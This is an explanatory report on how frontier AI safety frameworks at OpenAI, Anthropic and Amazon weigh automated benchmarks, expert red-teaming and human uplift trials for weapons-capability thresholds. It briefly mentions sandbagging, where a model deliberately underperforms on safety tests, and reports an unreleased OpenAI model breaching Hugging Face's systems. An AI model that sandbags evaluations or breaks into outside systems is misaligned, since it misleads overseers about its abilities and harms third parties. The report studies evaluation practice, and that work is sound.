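# How frontier AI safety frameworks weigh human trials against automated capability tests

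## What do safety frameworks decide, and what kinds of evidence can they use?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy stating which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable models and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

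The frameworks mostly cover a few extreme harms, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Nine of the twelve policies rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. Anthropic's first policy went further and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's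 RSP v3.0* recounts. (Anthropic rewrote that policy substantially in February 2026.)

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a May 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, treats thresholds based on a model's abilities as a compromise between thresholds based on risk and those based on the computing power used in training. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Risk is what matters, but a risk threshold would state how likely and how severe a harm may be, and nobody can estimate those numbers reliably. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. According to the brief, ability falls between the two, being easier to assess than risk and a better indicator of danger than computing power.

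### Who makes the call

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff run automated tests on every covered model before release and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper investigation, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. The board can reverse that decision. These arrangements may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

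According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), most developers separate the people who test a model from the people who build it, and some also separate the testers from the decision-makers, to shield them from project pressure. All of these people usually work for the company, though there is some outside scrutiny. For instance, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a section on external review of the company's risk reports.

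OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, and no test score triggers it automatically. This leaves a lot of room to disagree about how much each piece of evidence should count.

### Three kinds of evidence

As a harmless example, suppose a company worried that its model could teach complete beginners to straighten a buckled bicycle wheel, which normally takes practice.

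An **automated benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to the model and score with no human user involved. For the wheel, it might be 200 multiple-choice questions about spokes and tension, and a program would mark the answers. Anyone can repeat it on the next model and compare the scores.

In **expert red-teaming**, specialists probe a model to find what harmful help it can give. Two experienced wheelbuilders might spend a week questioning the model, sending it photographs and following up on its weak answers. They have no fixed list of questions, so they can find things that the benchmark's designers never thought of.

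A **human uplift trial** is a controlled study that compares people who have the model with people who do not, on the same task. Sixty beginners each get a buckled wheel. All of them may search the internet, and a random half also get the model. The researchers then count the straight wheels. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with the model, compared with a stated baseline:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate with the baseline alone)

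If 21 of the 30 people with the model succeed and 9 of the 30 without it, the uplift is 70% − 30%, or 40 percentage points.

These methods range from testing the model's knowledge to measuring what a person achieves with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* classes benchmarks and red-teaming as evaluations of the model itself, and controlled trials as evaluations of its effect on people. Red-teaming also involves a person, but unlike a beginner, that person already knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

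Trials also differ in how closely they match the real task. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's move toward more realistic tests. Anthropic began with a test of virology troubleshooting. It then ran trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical weapon, and it had also run a small wet-lab study, in which participants do physical laboratory work. The company calls the written trials "imperfect proxies" because a plan on paper leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

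All three methods depend on proxies, which are measurable tasks that stand in for harmful ones. No one can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so even the most realistic trial measures success at a similar but safer task, and someone has to argue that the two tasks are similar enough.

Time and resource demands push developers towards testing the model alone rather than running trials with people. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a comparison with earlier models, mostly on automated benchmarks, takes days. A closer look at specific dangerous skills takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating a whole threat scenario, which for misuse usually means a trial with people, takes so many resources that the Forum suggests doing it periodically rather than for every model.

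### Thresholds about people, tests of models

The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' biological thresholds in May 2025 and found that they varied only slightly. Each concerned whether a model could significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this the "non-expert uplift" threshold. Companies describe the non-expert differently. For example, OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, while Amazon specifies only that the person is not an expert in the subject. Several frameworks also have thresholds for help to trained scientists, but the Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people.

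Taken literally, a threshold of this kind is a claim about what a person with certain training could do with the model but could not do nearly as well, or at all, without it. The human uplift trial is the method that measures this directly.

Most published testing has not compared what people can do with and without a model. In a separate brief on biology, the Frontier Model Forum listed 18 public documents from 2023 and 2024 that describe or mention safety evaluations. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies, with some using more than one method, so two thirds included no controlled comparison of people. The list is old and incomplete, but more recent work follows the same pattern. In 2026, the independent evaluator SecureBio tested an OpenAI model with a battery of benchmarks and open-ended manual exploration, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release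 Testing Report*. The central complaint of *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), is that safety evaluations emphasise static benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming, when the core measure should be how much more harm a user could do with the model than with conventional tools. The paper argues for a change of practice but does not test one.

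A practical reason for favoring automated tests is speed. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed evaluations that could keep pace. Its automated tests are designed as proxies. The company sets in advance a score that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold, and it can order slower studies to check. This arrangement is reasonable as long as a model's score predicts how well people do with its help, which is an assumption until someone tests it on people.

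The mismatch does not affect every threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity concerns a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testing the model by itself is appropriate for thresholds like this one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the threshold.

Even a perfect trial would not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the thresholds are defined by words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges are ambiguous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, raises the same problem with Amazon, which plans to measure "material uplift" through controlled studies but does not specify how much uplift is material. Somebody has to decide, preferably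 before seeing the result, whether 40 points on the bicycle wheel is significant.

### Ruling out and ruling in

A test can be good at showing that a model is below a threshold (ruling out) and nearly useless for showing that it is above one (ruling in).

If the wheel quiz has four options per question, a model that scores 27% is barely doing better than chance. If beginners need that knowledge and the model doesn't have it, the model cannot give it to them, so the company can rule out the threshold without recruiting volunteers. If the next model scores 95%, the company can no longer rule out the threshold this way, but the score does not show that beginners can straighten wheels with the model's help. They might ask the wrong question, misread a correct answer or lack the feel for the tool. OpenAI accepts this point in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which states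 that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

A low quiz score can rule out a capability only if the quiz tests knowledge that the task requires, and experts can be wrong about what it requires. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A model may score badly because it refuses the questions, because the prompts are poor or because it is deliberately underperforming. Developers therefore often test a version that rarely refuses, and OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

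A human trial has roughly the opposite strengths. If beginners with the model regularly succeed where beginners without it fail, that is strong evidence for ruling in, at least on the proxy task. A trial that finds no difference is harder to interpret. If a model raises the success rate from 10% to 30% but only four people receive it, the chance that none of them succeeds is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the trial could easily miss a real effect. Anthropic's first wet-lab study had eight participants and found no uplift, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. A large trial can rule out uplift above a certain size.

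Positive results also need careful interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a rigorous study gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and the materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

A model can score too high on benchmarks for a company to rule out that it has crossed a capability threshold, even when no human trial exists to show that it has. Companies have sometimes treated such a model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. Such cases may well become more common as scores rise. Anthropic wrote that ruling out one threshold for the later Claude Opus 4.6 was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

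### Compared with what?

Uplift is the difference between two groups' results, so it depends on what the comparison group has as much as on the model. Suppose that 70% of beginners straighten the wheel with a new model. The invented figures below show how much the uplift can change with the comparison group.

| What the comparison group may use | Its success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
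| The tools of 2021 | 20% | 50 points |
| Internet search today | 30% | 40 points |
| Last year's AI model | 65% | 5 points |

A company testing the same model with the same volunteers would find a large gain over the tools of 2021 but almost none over last year's AI.

The frameworks use different baselines to measure uplift. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared against the tools of 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon against other publicly available research or tools. The Frontier Model Forum sees a case for fixing a year. With a moving baseline, each new model is compared with better tools, so the measured uplift can stay flat while the absolute danger grows. For example, ten successive releases could each add 5 points, for a total of 50, without any of them crossing a threshold of 10.

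But a fixed-year baseline becomes less useful over time, and the Forum calls the right baseline an open question. Once anyone can download a model that far exceeds the tools of 2021, every new model will exceed them too, and the comparison will no longer show whether withholding a new model would make anyone safer. Researchers also cannot fully recreate 2021 conditions for a control group. They can give it a search engine and forbid AI tools, but it will still find today's web pages, some of them written by AI.

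## What do the companies' written frameworks say about each kind of evidence?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits in its framework to running a human uplift trial before deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and treats studies with people as optional. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but now promises only to publish its evidence and reasoning.

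### OpenAI starts with automated tests

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was the first to divide capability tests into "Scalable Evaluations" and "Deep Dives". Scalable Evaluations are automated proxy tests, and Deep Dives are the slower studies that check them.

OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release, and to an AI agent that only staff will use if the agent is a substantial advance. An older model can need testing again when the conditions of its release change, for example if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

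Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could. They use its most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks. If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, they should also account for fine-tuning, since an attacker could then fine-tune the model. For biological weapons, experts in the field have written tests of how useful the model's information would be to someone making one. Other tests measure whether the model can operate relevant tools itself.

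OpenAI calls the preset score for a Scalable Evaluation an "indicative threshold". The framework does not list these scores, so an outsider cannot tell from it how demanding they are.

If a model's automated test scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. A model can therefore pass on automated results alone, without any testing by experts or volunteers.

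Automated results can also be enough to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, because the panel may make that finding without ordering a Deep Dive first. This is a sensible precaution. OpenAI starts work on safeguards before any formal finding, when a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

The main text of the 2025 framework gives the panel no rule for handling unclear evidence beyond the option of gathering more. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written in 2026 to meet legal requirements, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This practice is cautious, but the 2025 procedure does not require the panel to repeat it.

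OpenAI aims for evaluations with both "high precision" and "high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. In the bicycle wheel example, suppose that three out of ten models could teach beginners to straighten a wheel, and that the quiz flags eight models, including those three. Its recall is 3/3, or 100%, but its precision is only 3/8, or about 38%. Such a quiz is good for ruling out a capability but poor for ruling one in. OpenAI later admitted that some of its tests cannot rule a model in, which suggests that precision has been the harder goal.

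OpenAI also considers whether it can measure a danger when deciding which ones to track. A danger becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and regular tests, only if the company can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for harm. The danger must also meet four other conditions, such as being severe and having a plausible cause. Other serious dangers may go on a research list. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming that the model's true ability is at the high end of the plausible range.

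### Deep Dives are optional

OpenAI says a Deep Dive may consist of expert red-teaming, consultations with specialists or "resource-intensive third party evaluations", such as biological wet-lab studies. Its Safety Advisory Group can also request anything else it thinks useful.

The main text does not mention a controlled comparison between people with and without the model, and a wet-lab study need not include one. Researchers could learn a lot about where a model's advice fails by watching ten beginners use it in a laboratory, but they could not calculate uplift without a comparison group.

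OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, in other words uplift. It is odd, then, that none of the required tests has to include a comparison of what novices can do with and without the model.

The framework sets no timetable for Deep Dives either, although OpenAI promotes "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations" in the introduction. The panel decides when to ask for a Deep Dive, even if automated results suggest that a model is close to the Critical level. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with independent testers, but only "when available and feasible".

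The lack of a timetable matters because high-scoring models are the ones likely to get a closer look. Suppose the indicative threshold on a test is 75% and a model scores 60%. If novices can already do far more with this model than without it, OpenAI has set the threshold too high, but it will find this out only by studying a model that scored below the threshold. A panel that ordered Deep Dives only after high scores would discover its false alarms but not its misses. OpenAI's procedure permits Deep Dives on low-scoring models but has no step that triggers them.

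OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised clearer guidance on how the company evaluates its models. One early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the new version was clearer about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not state how much assurance OpenAI needs. Similarly, the sections on evidence describe a process in some detail but do not state how strong the resulting evidence has to be.

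### Has OpenAI replaced version 2?

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the framework dated to 2023.

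The replacement does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still seems to be OpenAI's current text on evidence. In May 2026, when announcing the companion document on legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On September 1, it was still applying the framework's Critical threshold to Astra. On November 18, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research in sealed-off environments through to public release.

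The changes OpenAI described in August mostly concern training. The company wanted to monitor models more closely, isolate them better from the internet and collect stronger evidence that they behave as intended. It did not propose new evidence for the biological thresholds or mention trials with people.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, hints at a broader change from tests to arguments. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Ideally, this would amount to a "safety case", an organised, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is working on a framework to codify it. Anthropic had started to move in this direction two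 years earlier.

### Anthropic gave up preset tests

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on evaluations that the company specified in advance and had to run every three months. The evaluations were supposed to leave a buffer between the current model and the threshold, equal to a sixfold increase in scale, so that the company would have some warning before a later model crossed it.

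A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rules and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with others it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

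These problems were quite different, though. Better discipline would have fixed the late evaluations and the missing techniques. Anthropic did not know how to meet the buffer requirement, because its methods could not predict with confidence how much a larger model would improve. The autonomy tasks showed that when a policy sets tests in advance, it can hold a company to an old test after the company has built a better one.

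Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, dropped the preset evaluations and instead required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. In the changelog to its current policy, Anthropic explains that preset tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Anthropic's most accurate tests were also changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

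The same version lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, or less if the model's effective compute (a measure of training scale that also accounts for better algorithms) grew fourfold before then. Anthropic had found that testing every three months led its teams to repeat evaluations when they could have been improving them. A longer interval allows more time for slow evidence such as human trials, although the company did not give this as a reason.

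In version 2.1 of its policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Its reason was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The policy therefore no longer guaranteed that anyone would know what result would count as dangerous before a model was close to producing it.

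Anthropic's reasons for the change are good, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has followed its policy. They can check whether a company ran a named test by a certain date, but it is much harder to show that its argument was not good enough. The lapses of the first year were recognisable as lapses only because the policy had been so specific.

### What Anthropic requires now

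In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic asks for "a strong argument" instead.

The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, trying to do without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

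Once a model has crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic asks the developer to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. A human trial would be an obvious source of evidence, at least for the lower threshold. But the argument is broader than a finding about capability, so strong safeguards could support it just as well as evidence that novices gain little from the model.

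Under a purely capability-based policy, a high benchmark score might lead to a human trial to find out whether the score reflects real help. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company could instead accept that the model is dangerous without safeguards and focus on showing that the safeguards work. It might then never learn how large the uplift was.

Anthropic presents the "strong argument" standard as a recommendation for the whole industry and writes that it cannot commit to following the standard alone. It commits more firmly to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include the evaluations of the models it covers, other relevant evidence and Anthropic's view on whether it has crossed the thresholds. Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model.

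Risk Reports must include "capability and alignment evaluations", but the policy does not specify which types. It mentions red-teaming as a way to test safeguards and to check the company's methods for auditing a model's behaviour, but not as evidence of whether a model has reached the weapons thresholds. Neither the policy nor its appendices mention human trials.

Anthropic has nevertheless chosen to run human trials, including the written exercises and the small wet-lab study described in the previous section. It could stop running them without breaching its current policy, as long as it published whatever evidence it used instead.

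### Who can demand better evidence at Anthropic?

Anthropic's experts carry out the risk assessment and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps in the evidence and weaknesses in the methods, and the company "will usually also" ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They could presumably send it back for more testing, but the policy does not describe a step like OpenAI's request for a Deep Dive.

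Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only when Anthropic's justification for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review. The reviewers receive a version of the Risk Report with few or no redactions and comment on the quality of its reasoning and whether it contains enough information. They can criticise the lack of a human trial and recommend one, but the policy does not give them the power to order one.

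Anthropic must get an external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automated AI research, so a model could cross both weapons thresholds, and the company could withhold important parts of the evidence from the public, without a review being required. Roughly once a year, a separate outside check examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

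Anthropic's threshold for automated research is hard to turn into a precise test. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years' normal progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold per year, the doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, adding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The evidence would come largely from observing the pace of AI development rather than from benchmarks, red-team exercises or controlled trials.

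### The two frameworks side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
| Date | April 2025 | July 2026 |
| Default evidence | Automated tests with preset scores | Capability evaluations of no specified type, plus written reasoning |
| Expert red-teaming | Optional, in a Deep Dive | Mentioned for safeguards and behaviour audits only |
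| Human trials | Wet-lab studies are an option; no mention of a controlled comparison | Not mentioned |
| Who can call for more | The Safety Advisory Group can request a Deep Dive | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge adequacy; the trust can request an external review |

Amazon's framework includes a plan for controlled studies, which gives human trials a clearer place than they have in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Those two frameworks are also not a reliable guide to what Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI have written. METR found common elements across the industry's policies but stressed that each one "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management". The shared elements include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, a schedule for evaluations and some form of oversight. These govern how carefully and how often a company tests, so a company could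 satisfy all of them using only automated benchmarks.

### No weights and no rule for conflicts

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic assigns weights to the different kinds of evidence or explains in its framework what should happen when they conflict.

Suppose a model scores 95% on the wheel quiz, experts find its advice excellent, and a trial with 60 beginners measures an uplift of only 5 percentage points. One decision-maker might trust the trial because it measured what matters. Another might object that 60 people are too few, or that the beginners would have done better with more practice using the model. Both could defend their conclusions under either framework. OpenAI's closest thing to a rule is listing an evaluation's "methodological robustness" as something the panel may consider.

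Fixed weights would probably be a mistake, because a rule that human trials always count for more than benchmarks would favor a careless study of eight people over a well-designed test. But a framework could still set rules such as how large a trial must be before a finding of no uplift can outweigh high benchmark scores, or which way to decide when the methods disagree. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set rules of this kind.

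For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category and the reasons for its decision, with redactions where it considers them necessary. Anthropic promises to publish its reasoning in its Risk Reports and to disclose each redaction. Outsiders can therefore learn how a company weighed its evidence only after it has made its decision, and only from what it chooses to publish.

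## What evidence has settled real threshold decisions?

Human trials have seldom settled a company's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological or chemical weapons. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, without establishing that it had. The clearest exception is a study Amazon published in 2026, which was large enough to find a problem with one type of weapon but not with three others.

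### Claude Opus 4 was too close to call

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds. This earlier version of the threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, reporting how they tested its safety. In the card for these two models, Anthropic separated tests for ruling a threshold out from tests for ruling it in, and most were for ruling out. Anthropic explained that ruling in was "much harder and more complex" because it typically takes a human uplift trial.

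Anthropic ran one trial in which participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%.

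Anthropic expressed uplift as a ratio of these scores instead of a difference:

uplift from Claude Opus 4 = 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

The exact figures in the card are 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. All participants, including those with Claude, made critical errors.

Anthropic used two cut-offs from its threat analysis. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

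That caution is justified because the groups were small. The card gives a margin of 13 points on the average for both the internet-only and Claude Opus 4 groups. Even if this margin only describes variation between individuals, a rough calculation with nine people per group puts the true ratio between about 1.8 and 3.6. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4 gives about 1.2 to 2.5, all below the cut-off.

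No result could have reached the upper cut-off. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a score of 100% would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a raw gain of 0.8, was also impossible because the largest possible gain was 0.75. By Anthropic's own numbers, the trial could only help to show that the threshold had not been reached.

The other tests gave conflicting answers:

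| Evidence | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more adds significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Expert red-teaming over three days | None; experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
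| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The virology questions with images were no longer useful, because even an older Claude model beat the experts' average. On the knowledge questions, both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

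On one of the long virology tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored above the level that Anthropic had chosen as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. If the cut-offs had been binding, this test would have put the model over the threshold even though the planning trial cleared it. Anthropic considered all the evidence together instead of letting either result decide. It concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes these safeguards, which include separate AI models, called classifiers, that screen conversations and block dangerous content.

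The trial may have mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the extra safeguards. The lower uplift and the weaker results in red-teaming and on the virology tasks supported that decision. However, the volunteers used an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable than the released one.

Small as it was, the trial was unusual. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a July 2025 index of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with one. (OpenAI had run a controlled study of GPT-4 with 100 participants in 2024.)

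### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 persisted. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it used biological risk as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

To get better evidence, the company had supported a large wet-lab trial, apparently the 153-person study of mid-2025 models that came out the same month. It still found the results ambiguous, partly because these trials take so long that developers have stronger models by the time the results arrive.

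This delay makes slow trials much better at showing uplift than at ruling it out. If novices gain a lot from a mid-2025 model, they will probably gain at least as much from a better one, so the finding stays useful. A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date quickly because the next model could be different.

Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that a 2023 experiment had found no statistically significant difference between attack plans from people with and without AI models. In Anthropic's own trials, which had a similar design but used newer models, people with AI did much better than those without. A company still relying on the 2023 result in 2025 would have been wrong, at least about planning.

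Anthropic also described a drawback of acting without clear evidence. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It could add safeguards to its own models while unsure whether they had crossed a threshold, but it then had only a weak argument for others to do the same.

### Amazon's study of 527 people

Amazon's framework had left "material uplift" undefined. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) defined the term in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and used their definition to test an unreleased model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, and the rest were from the company Nemesys Insights.

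The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 produced usable attack plans. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a relevant degree. The nuclear part had no minimum. Each person worked on only one type of weapon, in one of three groups:

- The crossover group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with the model on the second.
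- The control group wrote plans without the model on the first day and did not return.
- The treatment group wrote plans with the model on the first day and did not return.

People without the model could search the internet. The session lasted six hours on the first day and four on the second. For each type of weapon, each group had 35 to 49 people, several times as many as in Anthropic's trial.

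This design measures two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is how much better plans are when people write them with the model from the start, compared with all the plans written without it. "Revisionist" uplift is how much a plan improves when its writer uses the model to revise it.

Two technical experts and two specialists in attackers' operations graded each plan, and the researchers brought in extra graders when the grades differed widely. The graders did not know who had used the model, and staff removed comments in the plans that would have revealed it. The grades covered accuracy, completeness and the chance of success, among other things.

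To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons, and had to be at least 10% of the grading scale (10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%). One measure was enough, as long as it met both criteria for generative uplift and for revisionist uplift.

The researchers also had experts judge whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The model met this standard if at least 10% of the sample was at expert level.

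| Weapon type | Share rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

Amazon's results are strong evidence that a comparison group can change the outcome of an evaluation. If Amazon had looked only at the quality of the model's instructions, it would have flagged all four types of weapon. In the controlled comparison, only the radiological plans showed material uplift, even though the model's chemical instructions were about as good as its radiological ones.

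In response, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters before releasing the model more widely. Gupta and colleagues report that the improved model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon retested it. They give no sample size or scores for the retest, so it is hard to know how much to trust it.

### How far to trust Amazon's result

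The radiological finding is less clear than the table suggests. Amazon's rule requires both generative and revisionist uplift, but in the text, Gupta and colleagues report significant uplift only in the technical quality of plans that people wrote with the model from the start. They do not explain there how the revised plans met the rule.

The measure of revisionist uplift also does not separate the model's help from the benefit of four more hours and a fresh look, because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. Requiring generative uplift as well partly guards against this problem, because the extra time cannot explain an improvement in first-day plans.

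But Amazon's requirement makes it easier to miss a real danger, because an attacker needs only one good way to use a model. Under this requirement, a model that greatly helps people write plans but doesn't help them revise plans would not count as providing material uplift. This could realistically happen, since the study found significant changes in opposite directions for at least one type of weapon.

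The correction for multiple comparisons similarly reduces false alarms but makes real effects harder to detect. For a safety test, missing a dangerous model is usually the worse mistake. The three negative results therefore show that no improvement was large and consistent enough to meet a strict rule, but the model may still have given meaningful help. For chemical weapons, the operational side of revised plans came close to the cut-off.

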